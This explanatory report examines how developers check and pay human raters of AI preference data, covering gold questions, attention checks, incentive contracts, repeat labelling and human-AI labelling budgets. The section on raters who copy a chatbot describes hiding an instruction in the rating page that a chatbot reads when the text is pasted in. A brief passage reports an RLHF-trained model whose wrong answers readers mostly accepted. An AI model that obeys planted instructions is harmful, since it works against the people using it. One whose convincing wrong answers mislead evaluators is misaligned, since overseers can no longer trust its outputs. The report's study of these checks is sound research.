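Suppose a rater must get at least 8 of 10 gold questions right. Someone who guesses every time has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance. A rater who guesses on 30 percent of questions and gets the rest right is 85 percent accurate and passes 82 percent of the time. A ten-question test therefore catches most raters who always guess, but it passes most of those who guess only some of the time and fails 7 percent of good raters.

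The difficulty of gold questions matters as much as their number. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments would have passed a test made up only of mismatched responses, so the questions need to include the kinds of error the developer wants raters to find.

An attention check is a simpler test of whether a rater is reading at all. For example, a sentence in the middle of a response might tell the rater to pick the second option. This can catch a rater who clicks without reading, but only at that moment, and it doesn't show whether the rater checks facts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency they found because people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, but they give no separate figures for those people.

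The table shows how four habits would fare on different checks.

| Rater's habit | Same comparison again | Responses in swapped order | Easy gold question | Gold question with a subtle false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Always clicks on the left | Always the same answer | Always the opposite answer | Right half the time | Right half the time |
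| Always picks the longer response | Always the same answer | Always the same answer | Right if the better response is longer | Right if the better response is longer |
| Skims for an overall impression | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer | Usually right | Often wrong |

To catch the third habit, choosing the longer response, gold questions have to include pairs in which the shorter response is better. If the longer response is usually correct, raters who always choose it will score well.

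Someone has to decide the correct answers to gold questions, and a mistake penalizes raters who answered correctly. Matters of taste have no correct answer, so a gold question about them measures agreement with whoever wrote it. That is appropriate if raters are meant to apply the developer's standards, but not if they are meant to represent the public.

Raters may also learn to recognize gold questions and be careful only on those, especially if the same ones keep coming up or are much easier than the rest. New gold questions of ordinary difficulty are harder to spot. Spreading them through a session lets the developer see whether accuracy falls over time, which a test at the start would not show.

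Gold questions can also help developers decide what counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking attentive raters to score some clear cases twice, then setting the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between their two scores. This threshold is easier to justify than a fixed one of 15 points, because some tasks produce more variation than others. Developers can tie bonuses to these checks (see the next section).

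### Product users

Most of these checks don't work on people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Users write their own prompts, so the developer has no answer key, and few would agree to judge the same comparison twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes a check that only requires the product to generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's response more often.

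If attentive users pick the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5),

where η is 1 for a fully attentive user and 0 for someone who clicks at random. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time, and a user with η = 0.25 does so 56 percent of the time. Over 50 comparisons, chance moves each figure by about 6 or 7 percentage points, so most users of the two types would be distinguishable.

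The developer has to get μ from another source, because a user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or clicking mostly at random with μ at 1. The researchers suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts. They then use expectation-maximization, the method behind Dawid-Skene, to estimate how attentiveness varies among users.

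They tested this with 400 simulated users, each of whom made 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were coin flips. They trained models with DPO either on all the labels or only on those from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive, then measured how often each beat the original model. Filtering raised the win rate by 4 to 6 percentage points in three of the four main tests and by 1 point in the other.

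The gap between the models that wrote the responses also mattered.

| Share of attentive choices for the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, attentive and random users both pick each one half the time, so the method can't tell them apart. A very weak second model makes attention easier to detect, but its responses may be too poor to be much use for training. It would also give users of a real product some bad answers.

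The simulation suited the method because every attentive user had the same taste, and inattention always meant random clicking. Real users may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's responses, for example if they are shorter, but the method would treat those users as careless and drop their labels. A user who always picks the longer response would look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. Someone who asks about a subject on which both models are equally good would look inattentive even if she reads carefully.

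The researchers mention that attention might vary with the prompt. For example, users might read short answers closely but skim long ones. Estimating attention for each comparison would avoid discarding all the judgements of a user who is only sometimes careless. But each user makes few comparisons of any one kind, so those estimates would be less certain.

### Raters who copy an AI's answer

A paid rater can paste both responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its choice as her own. This goes beyond the help that Liu, Zeng and colleagues allowed in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The developer then pays for human judgement but gets AI feedback, and records the chatbot's biases as human preferences.

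A rater who gets her answers from a chatbot may even do better on the usual checks. A capable chatbot will get most gold questions right, including many with factual errors that a hurried person would miss. It may also be more consistent than a person from one day to the next. She can hide her speed by waiting before she answers, and a written explanation proves little, because the chatbot can write that too.

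Copying also makes agreement between raters misleading, just as shared AI suggestions do. If three of the five raters on every comparison copy the same chatbot, the majority label is always the chatbot's choice.

A developer can look for raters who copy a chatbot's choices by using comparisons where careful people and chatbots are known to disagree. Suppose careful raters pick the chatbot's choice on such comparisons only 30 percent of the time. If their choices are independent across comparisons, the chance that a given careful rater matches the chatbot on at least 15 of 20 is less than 1 in 20,000. But an honest rater may favor the same kinds of answers as the chatbot, such as long and well-organized ones, which makes many matches much more likely. A high match rate is therefore a reason to talk to the rater, but it doesn't prove that she copied. The test also detects copying only from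 the chatbots the developer includes.

Technical checks have similar limits. The rating software can record when a rater copies text or leaves the page, but not when they photograph the screen with a phone. A developer can also hide an instruction in the page that people won't see but a chatbot will read if the text is pasted in. This may catch careless copying, but it won't catch a rater who copies only the visible text, and a blind rater's screen reader might read the instruction aloud.

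Allowing some AI help openly may work better than banning it. Raters could record their own choice first, as in the study by Mendonça and colleagues, then consult a chatbot and say whether it changed their minds. This still depends on raters being honest about the first answer, and they have less reason to be if only the second answer affects their pay.

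## Paying for effort and choosing what to ask

Checks can catch careless work, but a developer would rather prevent it, and pay is the obvious tool. Close reading takes effort that the developer can't see from the label, a problem economists call moral hazard. A rater who cares only about money and ease has no reason to read closely if she is paid the same whether or not she does.

The developer also has to decide which judgements to buy. The same money can pay for new comparisons or repeats of old ones, close comparisons or easy ones, and a few human labels or many AI ones.

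### How much a check reveals

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe a rater by her commitment η, the share of comparisons she judges carefully. She guesses on the rest. The company can estimate η by having an expert label some of the same comparisons, or by giving the rater some comparisons twice. In both cases, the chance that two labels match is

(1 + c × η)/2,

where c measures how informative the check is. At c = 0, a careful rater matches no more often than one who guesses.

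When raters are checked against an expert, c depends on how clear the comparisons are. If careful raters and experts each pick the more popular response 70 percent of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful rater then matches the expert on 58 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for a rater who always guesses. When raters are checked by repeating comparisons, c depends on how often a careful rater contradicts herself. If she does so 1 percent of the time, c is 0.98.

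The table applies this formula to two raters, one who is always careful and one who is careful 80 percent of the time. The last column shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell them apart with a 5 percent chance of misjudging either one.

| Type of check | Always careful: matches | Careful 80% of the time: matches | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, comparisons that split people 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
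| Expert, comparisons that split people 70–30 | 58% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Repeats, careful raters match 99% of the time | 99% | 89.2% | 50 |
| Repeats, careful raters match 68% of the time | 68% | 64.4% | 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues favour repeats because a careful rater should agree with herself even when others disagree. The third row, which uses the same 99 percent as their simulations of pay, supports them. The last row uses 68 percent, the rate at which people agreed with themselves in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Some of those people may have been careless, but the figure suggests that 99 percent is optimistic for ordinary comparisons, which is another reason to repeat clear comparisons.

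The researchers used preference probabilities from four datasets to calculate the minimum number of expert checks needed to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The minimum was between 100 and 500 on three datasets, where many comparisons were close, and far lower on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. These minimums are optimistic because they assume the expert knows exactly how the population splits on each comparison. For the 70–30 comparisons in the table, the same method gives a minimum of about 430 checks, far below the 10,000 needed with ordinary expert labels.

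If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly review would mean checking several hundred of them. According to the paper, a company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

The formula for repeats also assumes that a rater who read a comparison carefully the first time will do so again. If her attention instead varies independently from one reading to the next, a rater who is careful 70 percent of the time and otherwise consistent matches herself on 74.5 percent of repeats, as in the previous section, not the 85 percent the formula predicts. A company that used the paper's formula would conclude from 74.5 percent that she was careful only 49 percent of the time.

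### Bonuses and pay per match

The company can then tie the rater's pay to the results of the checks. In the model, the rater knows the terms before she starts and chooses the η that is best for her, weighing expected pay against effort. Each increase in care takes at least as much effort as the last. She also dislikes risk, so if her pay depends partly on luck, the company has to pay her more on average to make the job worth taking.

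This example uses invented payoffs and ignores risk aversion. A week's work at care level η costs a rater $200 × η² in effort, or $200 at full care (η = 1). Doing something else would be worth $600 to her. The company hides 50 repeated items in her work, and when she is careful, she always answers them the same way as before.

| Contract | Share she judges carefully | Average pay | Typical variation in pay |
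|---|---|---|---|
| $600 flat | 0% | $600 | $0 |
| $531, plus $250 for at least 46 matches | 93% | $773 | $43 |
| $55, plus $14.88 per match | 93% | $773 | $19 |

The last two contracts produce the same level of care at the same average cost, but the rater's pay is more than twice as variable under the bonus contract. Even at 93 percent care, she has a 3 percent chance of missing the bonus through bad luck. A risk-averse rater would want extra money to accept that uncertainty.

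The bonus must also be at least about $178 to make careful work worth her effort. With a smaller bonus, such as $150, she does best by guessing on everything, just as she would with no bonus.

Liu and colleagues prove how quickly each type of contract approaches an ideal in which the company can observe care directly. With n checks, the company's loss compared with this ideal shrinks in proportion to

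- 1/√(I × n × log n) for a bonus
- 1/(I × n) for pay per match,

where I is the information that one check provides about η. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss from pay per match to a quarter, but the loss from a bonus only to about 44 percent. The bonus does worse because the rater aims only slightly above the pass mark, so luck still affects whether she gets it. The researchers also prove that no contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than pay per match.

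The information per check is c²/(1 − c²η²). At η = 0.9, a check with c = 0.98 provides about 165 times as much information as one with c = 0.16, so pay per match would need roughly 165 times as many of the weaker checks to get equally close to the ideal. Improving the check can therefore matter much more than changing the contract.

The results depend on whether raters choose their effort from a few fixed levels or a continuous range, and on how they feel about risk. In earlier work, Frick and colleagues (2023) found that with a few fixed levels, bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast and are the best contract. A continuous range seems more realistic, since a rater can skim one comparison in ten or one in nine. If the rater is indifferent to risk, pay per match reaches the ideal with any number of checks.

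These results come from theory and simulation, with no paid raters, and a real rater could exploit the contract. The model assumes that careless labels are random, but a rater who always picks the longer response matches herself every time and would collect the full bonus without reading anything. Paying for matches may even encourage such shortcuts. To prevent this, a company would also have to base pay on suitable gold questions.

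A pass mark can also penalize honest raters. If careful raters agreed with their earlier answers on only 90 percent of repeats, someone who was always careful would score below a pass mark of 46 out of 50 more than half the time. The company could avoid this by setting the mark according to how consistent careful raters are, as the previous section described.

Liu and colleagues fix the number of comparisons, so their results don't settle whether to pay per comparison or per hour. Paying per comparison rewards speed. At an invented rate of 50 cents each, a rater who spends three minutes on a comparison earns $10 an hour, and one who skims it in one minute earns $30. Hourly pay removes this reward, but a rater can still skim and then rest until the next comparison is due, so either method needs some check on quality.

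Pay also can't make up for missing knowledge or time. Readers in an experiment by Wen and colleagues earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF.

### New comparisons or repeat labels

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways to use a budget of 12,000 labels. The first was to collect one label on each of 12,000 items, and the second was to collect three labels on each of 4,000 items and combine them by majority vote. They trained models of three sizes on four language tasks: spotting offensive text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and answering questions about news articles. The labels came from existing datasets with several labels per item.

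They also tested a compromise, with one label on each of 10,000 items and two more on the 1,000 items whose labels looked most likely to be wrong. They found these items by training a model on the first 10,000 labels and picking those where its predictions fitted the label worst. The table shows average scores across models. The last column comes from 12,000 items with high-quality labels, many of them combined from several votes, which would cost far more than 12,000 single labels.

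| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, three labels | 10,000 items, 1,000 relabelled | 12,000 items, high-quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Three labels per item did worse than one in all 11 combinations of task and model. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance. Repeat labels probably did worse because they had little to fix and the developer gave up two thirds of the items to get them. Even better labels on all 12,000 items raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, as the last column shows.

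The gains from relabelling suspicious items are too small to be sure of, but how the researchers chose the items clearly mattered. When they relabelled 1,000 random items instead, a mid-sized model did worse on all four tasks than with one label per item. In the sentiment task, about 57 percent of the items selected by the best method had the wrong label.

Most people would agree on the correct labels for these tasks, which is often not true of preference data. A rough calculation suggests that the result should still hold for preference data. When a model learns a general pattern from noisy labels, a label that is right with probability a is worth about (2a − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a label that is always right. If raters are right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4 percent of the time and is worth about 2.0 single labels. If they are right 90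 percent of the time, the vote is worth about 1.4. By this measure, a vote of three is never worth more than 2.25 single labels, although it costs as much as three.

Collecting several labels per comparison can still be the better choice when new comparisons are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each prompt. By the same calculation, if raters are right 70 percent of the time, three labels per comparison become the better value when obtaining a comparison costs about as much as a single label. If raters are right 90 percent of the time, obtaining a comparison has to cost about four times as much as a label.

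The case for labelling the same comparison three times is stronger when all three votes are kept instead of only the majority, but results on preference data still don't clearly favour repeated labels. For example, the agreement-based method in *ResponseRank* used fewer comparisons but far more labels.

Chen and colleagues cite two other situations where repeats help. Khetan and Oh (2016) found that single labels win only when raters are accurate enough, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that extra labels help with difficult items but aren't needed for easy ones. Whatever the size of the training set, a developer needs repeats to measure disagreement or compare raters directly. Test sets also need them to make the labels reliable, because every error in a test set distorts the results.

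### Choosing comparisons by predicted margin

Some new comparisons are more informative than others. If a reward model predicts that one response will win by a wide margin, the rater's label will probably confirm the prediction and change little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the score gap is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 when the gap is 0, 0.10 when it is 2 and 0.05 when it is 3. The developer doesn't know the true gap before buying the label but can use the reward model's prediction instead.

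In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this with an eight-billion-parameter language model they had already trained with DPO on 10,000 comparisons. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. The researchers scored the responses with DPO's implicit reward instead of a reward model. The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response became after DPO training. The predicted margin is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards.

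They then chose pairs with the smallest margin, pairs with the largest margin or random pairs, had them labelled and trained the model further. The smallest margins worked best and the largest worked worst, whether they chose one pair for each prompt or chose among prompts. A model trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got worse when they added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins.

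The advantage lasted over three rounds of writing, labelling and training. The model improved every round with small-margin pairs, but with random pairs it improved at first and then declined. Yang and colleagues also recommend spending more of the budget in the early rounds, because a better model then writes better responses for later ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. A GPT-4 judge gave a win rate of 13.5 percent for a budget that shrank each round, 13.1 percent for an equal split and 12.1 percent for one that grew. The reward model that supplied the labels rated the equal split slightly higher.

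The size of the model's margin only weakly predicted whether the model agreed with the label. Its predicted winner matched the label on 54 to 55 percent of small-margin pairs and 61 to 63 percent of large-margin pairs. Because the large-margin labels often contradicted the model, they should have been more useful than they were if uncertainty were the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that training on those pairs made the model overfit to cases it was already confident about.

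The rule may also depend on how much data the developer already has. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Muldrew and colleagues (2024) that favours large margins, on the theory that they change an untrained model faster when there are very few labels.

Another reward model produced all the labels in this experiment, so close pairs took no longer to label than obvious ones, and fatigue was not a factor. People often find the most informative comparisons the hardest to judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every label as equally expensive.

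In an example with invented numbers, a rater takes one minute to judge a pair with a gap of 2 and guesses 5 percent of the time. For a pair with no gap, she takes three minutes and guesses 20 percent of the time. After allowing for the guesses, a label on the pair with no gap provides about 1.9 times as much information but takes three times as long, so the pair with a gap of 2 is a better use of her time.

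The best comparisons to send to people are therefore those where the model is unsure but a careful person isn't. The reward model may give nearly equal scores to the short, correct answer about the sea and the long one with a false claim, while a rater who checks the claim has no doubt which is better. The predicted margin is just as small when two answers differ only in phrasing and the rater's label is close to random, so the margin can't distinguish the two cases.

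### Dividing the work between people and AI

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project, by a different group of Liu and colleagues, looked for such comparisons by selecting ones that resembled the reward model's mistakes and sending them to AI judges. The human annotators prioritized comparisons that an AI had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded those they couldn't decide, so most of their time went to comparisons with a clear answer.

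The project also reported that fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

It is less clear how many comparisons people checked. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification, or about 2 percent of the 26 million they finally used. But 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months comes to about 80,000 to 120,000, or less than half a percent. At the stated costs, those labels would have totaled roughly $8,000 to $82,000.

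This small human share seems to have made a large difference. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the starting data brought almost no gain. But an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The uncurated comparisons already had labels, many of them from AI models, so the lack of gain doesn't show that 12 million new human labels would have been useless.

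Many of those existing labels may have been the wrong way round. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in discarded comparisons and added these comparisons to the training data, the final model's average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They didn't check the swapped labels by hand, and they warn that some may be noisy.

The researchers also tested parts of the pipeline separately, using only its first round. Filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The score from AI filtering was 0.9 points higher when the judges were shown similar examples with human labels.

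A further test compared three ways of working for the same annotators.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes on what to look for as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups contained different comparisons, and reward models trained on them beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be chance. In this project, most of the value of human labelling came from people who had the means to check what they read. That fits the earlier evidence that raters miss factual errors when they only read the text.

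To find out which comparisons most need people, the researchers relabelled their human-verified comparisons in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labelled | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

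People outscored AI judges by 6 points on objective comparisons and by 13 points on subjective ones. This suggests sending comparisons that depend on taste to people and more of those about facts, mathematics and code to AI judges with tools, although the project's annotators prioritized objective comparisons. The table probably overstates how well the combined methods perform, because the annotators who provided the original labels could use AI tools themselves.

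By the rough measure used above for repeat labels, one unaided human label is worth about 1.5 AI labels on objective comparisons and 4 on subjective ones. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and an AI label guided by human examples costs 5 cents. At those prices, one human label costs as much as ten AI labels, so the AI labels would be the better buy in both cases only if their errors were independent. AI judges share many of their errors, so extra labels can repeat the same mistake across the dataset. The 0.1-point gain from AI filtering alone suggests that having more labels didn't make up for these shared errors.

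The sample budget is $50,000. Half of it buys 50,000 human labels, and the paper proposes spending the other half on 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each and several million automatic checks at 1 cent each. This plan exceeds the budget, because the guided labels alone would use the remaining $25,000. Cutting them to 300,000 would leave enough for a million automatic checks.

This division of work also favours some preferences over others. Annotators followed AI-written guidelines for each comparison and dropped comparisons they couldn't settle, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences. A developer who wants to know how the public divides on a contested question should pay people to judge the dropped comparisons.
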